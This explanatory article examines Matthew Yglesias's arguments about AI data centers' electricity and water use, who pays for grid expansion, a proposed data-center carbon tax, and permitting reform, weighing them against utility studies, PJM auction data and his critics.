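# Matthew Yglesias on AI data centers, electricity demand and permitting reform

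## What does Yglesias mean by energy abundance, and where do data centers fit in?

Matthew Yglesias is an American journalist who writes the politics and policy newsletter Slow Boring and co-hosts the podcast The Argument with Jerusalem Demsas. He writes about energy as a generalist, and in August 2026 he told the podcast Columbia Energy Exchange that energy matters too much to the rest of the economy to leave to climate specialists. He regards AI data centers, buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, as a valuable new use of electricity. He thinks the United States should build the power plants and lines to supply them and make data center companies pay for what they need.

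### Two flat decades, then growth

American electricity use barely grew from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s. More efficient equipment and a shift from manufacturing to services cancelled out the effect of a growing population and economy, as the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) explained in *After more than a decade of little change* (2025). Load growth, a rise in the electricity customers draw from the grid, has since returned. Demand rose 0.1 percent a year between 2005 and 2019 and about 1.7 percent a year between 2020 and 2025, according to EIA's *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026). As of October 2026, the agency forecast growth of 2.2 percent in 2026 and 1.6 percent in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year*.

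In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated data centers' electricity use by counting the servers and chips that manufacturers ship, multiplying by what each one draws, and adding cooling. They estimate that data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7 percent of US electricity. Their central case for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8 percent, within a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent.

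Data centers' share of the growth is harder to estimate. The International Energy Agency attributes about half of the 2025 increase to them in *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*, and expects them to account for about half through 2030. Smith and colleagues estimate a third for 2024 to 2030. Much of the gap comes from different forecasts of total electricity use. The Berkeley team used a national forecast from the body that oversees grid reliability. That forecast implies that total US electricity use will rise by roughly a third in six years, while the International Energy Agency expects growth of nearly 2 percent a year. Any forecast of data centers' share therefore also depends on how many new factories, electric cars and heat pumps it assumes.

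In the American system, customers pay for most of the new plants and wires. A regulated utility raises money from lenders and shareholders to build them, then recovers the cost through bills over the life of the asset, plus a return that regulators set. In some states, competing companies own the power plants and sell into a wholesale market, but utilities still recover the cost of the wires this way, and customers still pay for the power through their bills. The investment on which a utility earns its regulated return is its rate base, though Yglesias uses the term loosely to mean the customers. He told Columbia Energy Exchange that paying for infrastructure through bills is more regressive than a general sales tax, falling even harder on poor households relative to their income. He also warned that capping rates or keeping data centers out would hold bills down for a while but hinder everything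 the country wants to build later.

### Electricity too cheap to meter

In *The case for clean energy abundance*, published in Slow Boring in May 2026, Yglesias uses "abundance" to mean so much electricity that nobody bothers to conserve it. He takes this standard from Lewis Strauss, the chair of the Atomic Energy Commission, who hoped in 1954 that nuclear reactors would make electricity "too cheap to meter". The electricity has to be clean, because burning coal on that scale would cover the country in smog.

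Yglesias wants so much energy because some technologies already work and are held back only by the cost of electricity. Chemists can make jet fuel from carbon dioxide in the air, for example, but basic physics makes the process waste a great deal of energy. Yglesias argues that electricity would still be far too expensive for making jet fuel even if clean plants replaced all coal and gas generation at no extra cost to consumers and also powered every car, truck and home heating system. If electricity became cheap enough, the waste would no longer matter. Synthetic fuel would undercut drilled oil on price, and aviation and shipping, which batteries are nowhere near able to power, would no longer be a special problem for climate policy.

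He reasons the same way about vertical farming. Growing crops indoors in stacks saves land, water and pesticide, but growers have to pay for artificial light, so the economics come close to working only for certain kinds of lettuce. He thinks radically cheap power would let the country quadruple its national parkland and still have room for housing. He doesn't say how cheap power would have to be for any of this to pay off, or when that might happen, so the argument is better read as a reason to want cheaper power than as a forecast.

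Yglesias insists that this vision breaks with the environmental movement, including the parts of it that use the word "abundance". His main example is Rewiring America, an electrification advocacy group that promises limitless clean energy for everyone in its slogan. He searched one of its reports and found the word "efficiency" 14 times, along with a good deal about managing household demand. That word count is weak evidence, but his Massachusetts example is better. A blogger had proposed that the state assemble 10,000 acres for large solar farms, which would mean cutting down forest. Yglesias thinks environmental groups there have enough influence to get such a plan adopted, and he takes their failure to do so as a sign of what they really value. He also recalled on Columbia Energy Exchange that the climate activist Bill McKibben had said a country like America does not need more energy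 on net. If he remembers correctly, the two men disagree about goals, and cost estimates will not resolve that disagreement.

In this picture, data centers are customers for electricity. They are a more ordinary use of power than synthetic jet fuel, but companies want to build them now and expect to gain from them. Because the companies are spending their own money, this is decent evidence of private value. Whether the public gains depends on who bears the cost of the grid and what the AI does.

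Yglesias also wants data center companies to buy the first few plants of new designs, such as advanced reactors. These early plants tend to be the most expensive, and the price may fall as builders learn. He grants that learning has lowered costs for some technologies but not others. The hyperscalers, the handful of technology firms that build the biggest data centers, have money and are in a hurry, so they might agree to buy early plants in exchange for permission to build faster.

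### The water argument

Slow Boring's July 2025 post *There's plenty of water for data centers* shows how Yglesias thinks about the industry. Responding to headlines about chatbots' water use, he begins by separating water use from water pollution. The New York Times had described a retired couple whose well filled with sediment after Meta began building a data center nearby. They had spent $5,000 on the problem and could not afford $25,000 for a new well. Yglesias calls this really bad and a legitimate thing to regulate, but it concerns construction practice and could happen next to a data center that used no water.

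Yglesias says farming uses far more water than everything else, especially farming that feeds livestock. Only about 5 percent of American beef cattle are grass-fed, and Utah's irrigated cropland grows mostly alfalfa and hay. Western states have long reserved a disproportionate share of their water for farms. Yglesias would charge the same price for water across all uses and let a golf course, an alfalfa grower and a data center each decide what the water is worth to them.

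And if fresh water does run short, people can make more by reverse osmosis, which pushes seawater through a membrane that holds back the salt. This took about 20 kilowatt-hours per cubic meter in the 1970s and takes 2.5 to 3.5 today, according to *How much energy does desalinisation use?* by the data researcher Hannah Ritchie. She estimates that desalinating all the water the average American uses at home, 310 liters a day, would cost $154.45 a year. At 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic meter and 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity comes to about $51, and she triples that because energy is about a third of the full cost. Yglesias mistakenly cites the $154.45 as the cost of drinking water alone, which would be about $2.30 a year, so his error understates his case.

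Irrigation is far harder. Yglesias, again citing Ritchie, says that replacing current US irrigation water with desalinated water would take 14 percent more electricity, and he concedes that nobody could do it economically. Ritchie calculates that, at British power prices, the desalinated water needed to grow one kilogram of wheat would cost about $0.66, while the wheat sells for about $0.22.

Still, using the totals from Smith and colleagues, the 14 percent comes to roughly 570 terawatt-hours, which is less than they expect data centers to use in 2030. That year's data center electricity could therefore desalinate all the water that American farms now use for irrigation. Yglesias concludes that water scarcity is manageable and that energy is the much more pressing constraint, and these figures support him at the national scale.

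But water systems are local, as an environmental engineer in Southern California who works on reverse osmosis pointed out in a comment under the Slow Boring post. A water utility generally runs one connected system, so if a big new user forces it to bring in a more expensive source, everyone in the service area pays. Ocean water is about the last source a utility would choose, because it corrodes the equipment and is far saltier than wastewater or brackish groundwater, which Southern California has mostly used instead. A town also can't simply give an alfalfa field's allocation to a data center, because irrigation water is often untreated and runs through different channels.

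Yglesias partly concedes this. He notes that companies choose sites for cheap electricity and give little thought to water, which can push up local water prices. He thinks local governments should therefore set property taxes and water charges so that a data center leaves them better off. That seems right, but a county can be short of water even when the country has plenty, and his approach leaves a lot to county officials who are bargaining with some of the richest companies in the world.

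### Virtual power plants and efficiency

A virtual power plant is software that coordinates many home batteries, car chargers and appliances so that they draw less power at peak times. Rewiring America's report presents this as a faster and cheaper way to meet rising demand than building power plants. Yglesias answered in the May 2026 Slow Boring post that a virtual power plant "does not generate any electricity", which is true but does not address whether it is faster or cheaper.

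By August he had softened, telling Columbia Energy Exchange that of course people should stagger their car charging, since a car parked overnight needs only about 90 minutes on a fast home charger. But he rejects the pitch that the country can do without new infrastructure, saying "The math doesn't work." Fewer than 10 percent of Americans drive electric cars, and switching everyone else, along with home heating in cold states, would take far more power than scheduling can free up. He was speaking from Maine, where a winter heating failure would kill people and 95 percent reliability is nowhere near enough.

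He did not show the math, but a rough version is possible. A grid needs enough capacity for its busiest hour and enough energy over the whole year. Virtual power plants help with the busiest hour, but changing when dishwashers run does not generate the extra energy that data centers need. In the central case in Smith and colleagues, annual data center demand rises by 457 terawatt-hours between 2024 and 2030, which is what 52 gigawatts of power plants would produce in a year of running day and night.

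Existing plants could generate some of it, though, because many sit idle outside peak hours. EIA analysts modeled faster demand growth through 2027 without adding any plants beyond those in their baseline forecast. Most regions coped, mainly by running gas plants more, though coal provided over half of the extra power in the Mid-Atlantic, Midwest and Southeast. Texas fared worse, with a 2027 wholesale price 79 percent above the baseline. Much of the country therefore has some spare capacity that demand management could use, but for now that capacity is largely fossil-fueled. This weakens the case for virtual power plants as climate policy and supports Yglesias's view that clean growth requires building clean plants.

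Dan Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, replied to the abundance post the same month in *Too Cheap to Meter?* on Legal Planet. Farber reads Yglesias regularly, often agrees with him, and supports building clean infrastructure to replace fossil fuels. But he objects that Yglesias dismisses efficiency and takes environmental harm too lightly, both in disregarding the Massachusetts forest and in treating smog as the only damage from coal. His more basic objection is that unlimited energy is a pipe dream, because it assumes away scarcity and therefore all of economics.

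Some of this criticism is wrong. Farber attributes the phrase about limitless clean energy to Yglesias, who was quoting Rewiring America's slogan to hold the group to it. Yglesias also explicitly acknowledges the land-use tradeoffs of wind and solar. But the economic objection is sound. Solar farms are expensive even though sunlight is free, and Yglesias himself told Columbia Energy Exchange that the country pays for infrastructure through consumer prices. If customers aren't charged for the power they use, someone else has to pay for the plants. Yglesias can still defend the weaker aim of making power much cheaper than it is today, which is all that his jet fuel and lettuce examples require.

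History also supports Farber on efficiency. The EIA partly credits efficiency for nearly twenty years in which the economy grew but electricity use did not. Yglesias attributes more of that to the loss of factories, and the agency does not say how much each contributed.

### The charge that abundance is a front for data centers

Legal Planet calls Yglesias a leading voice in the abundance movement, a loose network of writers, think tanks and donors who want to remove rules that slow housing, energy and other construction. The movement's best-known text is *Abundance* (2025), by Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. Critics on the left suspect that the movement serves the technology industry. Dylan Gyauch-Lewis of the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, argued this in *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, published in The New Republic in early 2026.

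Much of the evidence concerns who funds the abundance movement and who attends its conference. Open Philanthropy, which a Facebook co-founder launched, set up a $120 million fund for abundance ideas, and half of the money came from Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe. Two trade associations for technology firms sponsored the movement's 2025 conference, where the person who wrote President Trump's AI plan was a featured speaker. Inclusive Abundance, the movement's main organizing group, lists AI but not transit among its five core policy areas. Gyauch-Lewis also argues that abundance writers complain about the same tools that towns now use to stop data centers, namely community meetings, air quality standards and public interest lawsuits.

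Demsas answered in The Argument, the magazine behind the podcast, and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) quotes her reply at length in *An Argument with The Argument*. Demsas wrote that developers have little trouble building data centers, so they hardly need a movement to help them, and that the bills core abundance groups work on have nothing to do with data centers. She thought people were suspicious because they didn't believe anyone could sincerely care about the dull regulations that block housing, transit and clean energy. Gyauch-Lewis responded that local opposition has blocked or delayed tens of billions of dollars' worth of data centers, and that an official of one abundance group had testified to Congress in favor of exempting them from environmental review.

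The funding ties are real, and Demsas's claim about core groups depends heavily on which groups count as core. Gyauch-Lewis's New Republic article is inconsistent about how hard data centers are to build. It cites the construction boom as proof that America can build, but also celebrates the towns that are stopping it. Neither piece names Yglesias. The closest link is The Argument. The article lists the magazine's Silicon Valley funders but also credits it with good critical pieces on AI. "Front" would be an odd word for Yglesias anyway, since he defends data centers openly and gives reasons anyone can check.

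The procedural argument does apply to Yglesias, because speeding up approval of power lines may also speed up approval of the data centers they supply. Opponents of permitting changes have noticed that this argument is politically effective. Within hours of supporters releasing BAAJA, a federal bill to ease the building of transmission lines, pipelines and public transit, its critics planned to tie it to data centers, according to a leaked transcript that Heatmap describes.

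## Who should pay for the power, the grid and the emissions?

Yglesias thinks people worry too much about data centers' water use, but he takes the worry about electricity prices seriously. In *Avoiding a data center electricity price apocalypse* (August 2025), he explains that data centers need both new generation and new equipment to deliver the power. AI companies have so much investor money that they could outbid everyone else for the limited existing power and grid capacity. Most people would then experience the AI revolution mainly as a higher cost of living.

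Yglesias thinks governments could make data center companies pay for new infrastructure that other customers would use too, because the companies are in a hurry and don't much mind what electricity costs. He doesn't name a particular policy in the free part of the post. He writes that he knows of no answer that fits in a slogan and that the result will depend on many separate decisions.

Yglesias seems to be right about the companies' priorities. *Governing the Grid* (2026), a Phenomenal World essay in favor of public power, puts power at only 5 to 8 percent of the cost of building a data center. Some companies already pay extra for their own generators to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

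### How one customer changes everyone's bill

A data center can raise or lower other customers' bills, depending on how much it adds to the utility's fixed costs. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 terawatt-hours, so its customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour toward those costs. A new data center uses another 2 terawatt-hours. If serving it adds $100 million a year in fixed costs, the average falls to about 9.2 cents. If it adds $400 million, the average rises to about 11.7 cents, and the existing customers together pay about $167 million more a year.

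The break-even point is $200 million. Above that, regulators can still protect existing customers by charging the data center for all the costs it adds. In the $400 million case, the data center would pay 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Fixed costs are only part of a bill, though. In much of the country, bills also depend on the market price of electricity, which a big new buyer pushes up because the grid has to use more expensive power plants. A rise of 1 cent would cost the older customers another $100 million a year, even if the data center had paid for every wire.

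### What has happened to bills

Yglesias pointed out in 2025 that bills had risen unusually fast in Maine, which has few data centers, and unusually slowly in Virginia, which has many. He concluded only that data centers were not the whole cause, and he was right. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a review partly funded by Google's philanthropic arm, reports that Maine's household electricity prices rose by 9 cents per kilowatt-hour between 2019 and 2025, more than in any state but California. Recovery from the 2024 winter storms alone costs the average household served by Central Maine Power about $20 a month. But comparing two states can't show what Virginians would have paid without their data centers.

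*Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) compared price changes across 48 states from 2019 to 2024. Average prices ended up about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower in states where load grew by 10 percent more. Utilities had been spending heavily to replace old poles and wires, and those in growing states had more sales to spread the cost over. The effect on household prices was smaller and not statistically significant. Commercial customers led the growth, and the researchers think the usual ways of dividing costs have favored them.

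That study covered all load growth. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) tried to isolate the effect of data centers, which is hard because developers may pick states where they expect power to stay cheap. They therefore used the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state to predict where data centers would go. They estimate that data center growth between 2019 and 2024 cut the average household's rate by 6 percent. This assumes that, for a given population and economy, the old highway map affects electricity prices only through data centers. That is a big assumption, because highway mileage also reflects how large and spread out a state is, which could affect power costs in other ways. The finding that data centers lowered rates is therefore easier to believe than the 6 percent figure.

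Local studies, by contrast, lean slightly toward data centers raising electricity costs. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a research review by the consultancy E3, describes a Georgia Tech paper that found a small average increase in rates after a county got its first data center. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, nonetheless publicized the review under the headline *Report Finds No Evidence Data Centers are Driving Higher Residential Electricity Costs* (2026). Rutgers researchers (2026) compared ZIP codes that had similar bills before a data center opened. They estimated an increase of about $0.90 a month, which was not statistically significant, and warned that costs can take years to reach household bills.

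### The PJM auctions

The best evidence that data centers raise bills comes from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and in Washington, DC. PJM pays power plants to promise, usually three years ahead, that they will be available when demand peaks. It sets the price by auction, and customers pay it through their bills. The price jumped from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year, according to New Jersey's report *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). It has since risen above $320 and stayed there, and a temporary cap has kept it from going higher.

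Utility Dive reported in July 2026 that Joseph Bowring, whose firm is PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centers. That is about $440 over four years for each of the 67 million people PJM serves. Households pay less than that directly, because businesses pay part of it and, as PJM (2026) points out, utilities with their own plants or long-term contracts don't pay the auction price.

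Much of this money is for data centers that don't exist yet. In the December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centers, and about $6.2 billion of that was for sites that might open by mid-2027, according to Utility Dive. Customers will still have paid to reserve power for any that never open.

The auction results are largely consistent with the state studies, because both studies use data that end in 2024 and the first expensive auction took effect in June 2025. In 2025 household electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation, after roughly keeping pace with it since 2019, though Rivera Rivota and colleagues attribute this to a mix of regional causes. PJM also spreads capacity costs across a wide area, so a data center in Virginia can raise bills in New Jersey without making Virginia look worse by comparison. Watten and colleagues looked for effects on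 neighboring states and found none that were statistically significant, but they concede the test was weak. They also warn that the benefit could reverse if utilities can't build new supply.

Zhou, Xia and colleagues modeled that kind of squeeze in Texas in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026). They used a computer model to find the cheapest new plants, batteries and lines to serve 371 announced data center projects, which would draw 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In their main case, households paid 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or $16.40 a month for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices caused 68 percent of the increase, and charges for transmission lines caused the rest.

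The increase fell to 0.92 cents when the model allowed gas plants beside the data centers, and rose to 1.87 cents when data centers paid none of the transmission costs. Where the plants were built mattered about three times as much as whether data centers helped pay for the lines. Developers probably won't build every announced project, but even a quarter of the demand produced more than half of the wholesale increase.

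Yglesias wrote in 2026 that "with reasonable policy" data centers don't drive up electricity prices. The Texas model suggests that such a policy has to do more than bill data centers for their wires, because that would address only the smaller part of the price increase. Addressing the larger part requires more supply in the right places. This strengthens his case for building, but it also means households are exposed to higher prices until the new supply is built.

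### Ways to make data centers pay

Governments could require data centers to bring their own generation, so that they add supply along with demand. PJM's monitor recommended this in 2025, and the economist Paul Krugman endorsed it that August. In *AI Is Power-Hungry*, he argued that utility pricing makes ordinary customers subsidize AI. He cited a rise in retail electricity prices at a 9 percent annual rate over six months, but this does not show that data centers caused the increase.

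Bowring has since proposed that companies that can't bring their own power buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. Other customers would then stop paying for data centers that may never open. Seven large technology companies pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect households from the cost of powering data centers. Bowring told Utility Dive that the companies can't keep this promise in PJM without a separate auction.

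Utilities can also write a special tariff that makes large customers owe a minimum payment for many years, whether or not they use the power. A company can build a data center in 18 to 24 months, while a transmission line often takes seven to ten years, according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*. A utility therefore has to commit money long before it knows how much demand will appear. The minimum payment can protect other customers if a data center closes early. In the made-up example above, such a closure would otherwise leave them with $400 million a year in costs.

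The Phenomenal World essay questions whether state regulators can win good terms from companies that have more lawyers and can threaten to leave for another state. It proposes a federal tax of 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers' electricity, which would raise nearly $100 billion over ten years for the grid and for relief on bills. Raising that much would require data centers to use an average of about 670 terawatt-hours a year, slightly more than the Berkeley team's central estimate for 2030, so the forecast depends on the boom continuing. Yglesias told Columbia Energy Exchange that some kind of tax on new large users makes sense, if governments set it carefully.

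All these schemes need some idea of a fair share. Shuting Pomerleau of the American Action Forum, a policy group, asked what that would mean, since people all over the country use the services that data centers provide. She was speaking on *Data center distortions*, an episode of the podcast Faster, Please! Yglesias mostly avoids the question by treating the matter as a bargain. If a new line serves both a data center and a nearby city, a strict division of the cost would charge both. He would let the company pay for most of the line in return for getting its power sooner.

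### Caps on prices

Yglesias's complaint that bills are more regressive than a sales tax is at least partly supported. Very low-income families spend roughly 16 percent of their earnings on energy, over five times the share a median household spends, according to Phenomenal World. Yglesias gave no figures comparing bills with a sales tax.

Yet he also opposes capping rates or cutting the profits that regulators allow utilities, because he thinks this would hold back investment. PJM's price cap is only a partial test of that view, because it applies to wholesale capacity and not to household rates. Without the cap, the price in the July 2026 auction would have been $554.72 instead of $325, according to PJM figures in Techstrong.it. One market observer told Utility Dive that PJM was heading for an "intervention doom loop". Power Magazine reported that only about 525 megawatts of new or upgraded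 capacity won a place in the auction, roughly half of what a single 1-gigawatt data center would need.

Yglesias would predict this, but the cap is not the only possible cause. Even the capped price is eleven times the price four years earlier, yet little new supply has followed. The New Jersey report attributes this to uncertainty about how many data centers will open and about PJM's plans to change its rules. Waits for gas turbines are also approaching seven years. Lifting the cap would raise bills quickly but might not get many plants built sooner.

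Cheaper financing could also lower bills. Regulators allow private utilities a return of around 9.7 percent for shareholders, while the US Treasury borrows at about 5 percent. The Phenomenal World essay proposes a federal authority that would build lines and power plants with Treasury-backed bonds. That would make the same investment cheaper, though taxpayers would take on risks that shareholders now carry. Yglesias has also questioned whether bills are the right way to pay for infrastructure that will last for generations.

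### The National Cancer Shield

In Slow Boring's *Should data centers pay a carbon tax?* (online by early August 2026), Yglesias considers emissions and the special tax breaks that states and cities give data centers the two legitimate complaints about them. He says their emissions are not especially large compared with those of farming or industry. Andy Masley makes a similar point in his blog post *Do data centers only seem bad for the climate because we can see them?*, arguing that data centers draw attention because they concentrate so much demand in single buildings. Yglesias still thinks people should openly acknowledge that data centers add to emissions.

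Yglesias asks readers to imagine a National Cancer Shield that prevents all cancer in America for as long as it runs. If it needed 100 terawatt-hours of new electricity, the country would build the plants. The fastest way would be to burn a lot of natural gas, partly in inefficient turbines, because the best ones are scarce. Even a shield that ran on solar power would use land, power lines and construction crews that could otherwise have helped replace fossil fuels. Emissions would be higher than without the shield, but it would still be worth having.

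Climate targets make no allowance for unexpected growth in electricity demand, however useful the new demand is. Governments start from a temperature limit, work out how much the world can emit, and divide that among countries and states. A state that planned for 100 percent clean power will miss its target if demand grows faster than expected. Yglesias had already criticized such targets in *State-level climate targets don't make sense* (2024), which opens with a discussion of data centers' backup generators in Maryland.

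Yglesias suspects that some climate advocates call AI a bubble because it lets them avoid a choice. If AI is valuable, they must either ask people to give up something useful or accept more warming, and both are unpleasant to say. He grants that some people make the bubble argument in good faith.

This may be true of some advocates, but Bill McKibben backed a pause without calling AI worthless. In *My native intelligence considers AI data centers*, he argued that society should stop and think before letting AI remake it, "not to mention pouring far more carbon into the atmosphere". Having a motive to believe AI is a bubble also doesn't make the belief false. Yglesias's evidence that AI is valuable is that investors are paying for data centers, but investors would also do that in a bubble. The cancer shield avoids this problem because he stipulates that it works.

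Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking half of the leading AI companies into public ownership so that all Americans share the gains. Yglesias's strongest point is his reply that the warming hurts people all over the world, and people in the tropics most. Americans who find Houston or Phoenix too hot can move to a colder American city, but Nigeria and Bangladesh have no cold cities. Voters might force companies to share AI's wealth within the United States, but he finds it hard to see how it would be shared with the world's poor.

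### A carbon tax on data centers

Voters hate both carbon taxes and data centers, so Yglesias proposes a carbon tax that only data centers pay. He would set it at the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the worldwide harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide. He would also penalize American companies that use foreign data centers where no such tax applies.

The table below shows the tax for a site that draws 1 gigawatt all year. Burning natural gas releases about 0.18 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of heat, and dividing by a turbine's efficiency gives the emissions per megawatt-hour of electricity. The example assumes 55 percent efficiency for good turbines and 35 percent for poor ones, ignores methane leaks, and uses the Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of $190 per ton.

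| Power supply | Million tons of CO2 a year | Tax a year | Tax per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gas turbines | 2.9 | $540 million | 6.2 cents |
| Inefficient gas turbines | 4.5 | $860 million | 9.8 cents |
| 40% clean, the rest efficient gas | 1.7 | $330 million | 3.7 cents |
| 40% clean, the rest inefficient gas | 2.7 | $510 million | 5.9 cents |

Yglesias argued on Columbia Energy Exchange that a price on emissions pushes companies to improve in every way they can, including their choice of turbine. A company with poor turbines would save about $320 million a year by switching to good ones, and roughly $210 million more by then getting 40 percent of its power from clean sources. A rule that demanded fully clean power would give it no credit for either step.

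The Phenomenal World essay puts 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour at 15 to 30 percent of what data centers pay for electricity, which implies a price of 5 to 10 cents. At those prices, the tax would roughly double what an all-gas site pays for power, or more than double it if the turbines are inefficient. Many companies could probably bear the increase, since power is a small part of the cost of a data center.

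Yglesias admits that working out each site's emissions is a technical problem but thinks it is solvable. Emissions are easy to calculate for a data center with its own gas turbines, because an inspector can measure the fuel. On the grid, a new data center might make an old coal plant run more this year and lead someone to build a solar farm three years from now, and researchers still disagree about how to count such effects. Yglesias says the calculation needn't be perfect, which is fair for small errors, but a bad rule could defeat the purpose of the tax. If a company could avoid the tax by buying the output of an existing nuclear plant, the plant's former customers would use more electricity from gas and total emissions would not fall.

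Companies might also move their data centers. Robert Bikel, who directs a program on responsible business at Pepperdine University, warned in HeraldNet's *AI ought to pay a price for its environmental damage* that a high tax would push them to places with laxer rules, where they might pollute more. The penalty on foreign sites is meant to prevent this, and it could have some effect because American companies dominate the industry. However, it would not apply to foreign AI companies, and American officials would have to estimate emissions from power grids they don't oversee.

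On the politics, the share of people who blame data centers for higher electricity prices rose from 28 to 53 percent in a year, according to the Heatmap Pro polls in *Rising Electricity Rates*. Canada kept its carbon price for industry after dropping the one for consumers. Yglesias overstates his case when he says his tax would have no consumer-facing price, since AI companies could charge their users more. A commenter on his post argued that opponents just want data centers banned or slowed with red tape, even though a tax would have largely the same effect and would also raise revenue.

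The proposal also leaves out what happens to the money. Yglesias justifies the tax partly by the harm to people in poor, hot countries, but the revenue would go to the US government. The tax would prevent some emissions, but Nigerians and Bangladeshis would bear the harm from the rest without compensation.

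## What would he build, and which permitting rules would he change?

A carbon tax would give data center companies a reason to want cleaner power, but they can only buy it if someone builds the plants. Yglesias would build almost every kind: wind, solar, nuclear, geothermal and, for now, gas. He told Columbia Energy Exchange that the most important unfinished work in energy policy is transmission, the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances, and the process of connecting new plants to the grid.

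### Wind, solar and gas

Yglesias likes wind and solar but doubts that they can run a whole grid. In the free part of *Trump's insane war on renewable energy* (2025), he says environmentalists rely too much on levelized cost, which is a plant's lifetime cost divided by the electricity it produces. By that measure, another solar farm is cheap as long as the grid has gas plants to cover the nights, but the measure doesn't show what a grid running only on solar would cost. If solar power costs $40 per megawatt-hour and a third of it arrives when nobody can use it, the useful part costs $60, and the grid still needs batteries for the night and something else for a dark week in January.

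He thinks President Trump makes the opposite mistake. The administration has cut tax credits for wind and solar and imposed new regulatory barriers on them, although adding them to a mostly fossil-fueled grid is cheap. China generates more wind and solar power than the United States and also burns plenty of fossil fuel. Yglesias added on Columbia Energy Exchange that Texas, with its open market, is building a lot of renewables too. The comparison is good because places with such different systems are unlikely to share an ideological bias toward solar panels, but it doesn't show how large a share wind and solar can reach before costs climb.

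Gas plants fit well with renewables because they can start when the wind drops. Yglesias also credits the gas boom of the Obama years with lowering American emissions. He points to New England, which lacks pipelines and so imports gas by ship at the world price. This makes electricity expensive and electric cars a worse deal there, so he thinks blocking pipelines may not have helped the climate even locally.

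### The bet on nuclear and geothermal

Nuclear and geothermal plants can supply firm power, which is available whenever the grid needs it. Yglesias has long thought that a fully clean grid needs a breakthrough in at least one of advanced nuclear, advanced geothermal and batteries. He isn't committed to any one of them. In *The nuclear policy America needs* (2021), he complained that both sides treat being pro-nuclear as an identity and called the progress in solar technology staggering.

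He supports subsidizing new reactors because other countries might build them too. Nearly 90 percent of emissions come from outside the United States, and one more wind turbine in Maine will not change what India or Nigeria builds, but a cheap new reactor might. He mentions Germany's costly early solar subsidies, which some people credit with lowering the price of panels for everyone. Panels were already cheap when Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, President Biden's 2022 climate law, and Yglesias thinks much of its solar and wind subsidy paid for projects that companies would have built anyway.

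He calls the administration's nuclear program a reasonable bet and says it could solve a huge piece of the climate problem or be a total bust. Jason Bordoff, who hosts the podcast, thought nuclear power probably wasn't close to competing with gas or coal without government support, and Yglesias didn't dispute this. A risky program can still be worth funding if the payoff is large enough, but Yglesias doesn't estimate the chance of success, and reactors that haven't been built yet can't power data centers opening in the next few years.

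### Manchin's pipeline

Yglesias was already calling for easier permitting when AI companies were not yet buying much electricity. In October 2021 Slow Boring's *The case for more energy* argued that making zero-carbon electricity quickly matters substantially more than stamping out fossil fuels, but it left how to do this for later posts. He gave a fuller answer in September 2022, in Slow Boring's *Let Joe Manchin have his pipeline*. Manchin, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, had supplied a vote his party needed to pass the Inflation Reduction Act. In return he wanted permitting reform and the completion of the Mountain Valley Pipeline, which would carry gas from his state into Virginia.

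Yglesias urged climate groups to accept permitting reform. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. He called these reviews "basically bad", and he thinks they block too many useful projects along with the harmful ones. Delay hurts clean energy most, he reasoned, because it still needs to build its infrastructure, while fossil fuels already have theirs.

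The Revolving Door Project's *Yglesias' First Bad Permitting Argument* (2025), the first in a four-part series against him, disputes that NEPA is hurting the green transition. Figures from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, give its argument some support. Only about 1 percent of NEPA reviews are full environmental impact statements, and the median time to finish one has fallen from 3.6 years to 2.2. But a long power line across federal land is the kind of project that ends up in that 1 percent. The drop in review time is stronger evidence for the critics, though the two-year deadline Congress set in 2023 may explain part of it. Neither figure covers time spent in court or waiting for state approval.

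The group's *Yglesias' Second Bad Permitting Argument* (2025) disputes that reform would help renewables more than fossil fuels. Supporters of reform point to the projects awaiting permits. As of 2021, 42 percent of the projects stalled in NEPA review involved green infrastructure or conservation, according to New York Magazine's *Climate Hawks Should Have Given Joe Manchin His Pipeline* (2022). The R Street Institute's *Climate Relief Can't Wait for Utopia* reports that nearly 20 times as much offshore wind power was stuck in permitting as was operating or under construction.

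Those figures show that many clean projects were waiting, but not how many new fossil fuel projects companies would propose under easier rules. When Yglesias wrote in 2022, electricity demand had been nearly flat for years, and it was reasonable to treat the fossil fuel system as already built. Now companies want new gas plants and pipelines for AI data centers, so fossil fuel companies have more to gain from faster permits than they did then.

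Congress ordered approval of the Mountain Valley Pipeline in 2023, as part of a law raising the debt limit, and gas began to flow the next year. The law did little for transmission. Yglesias told Columbia Energy Exchange that when Princeton researchers estimated how far the Inflation Reduction Act would cut emissions, they assumed in their footnotes that the country would fix its transmission problems. The country didn't fix them, and in 2024 Manchin tried again with the Republican senator John Barrasso. Their bill, which paired transmission with oil and gas provisions, also failed to become law.

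### Trading pipelines for power lines

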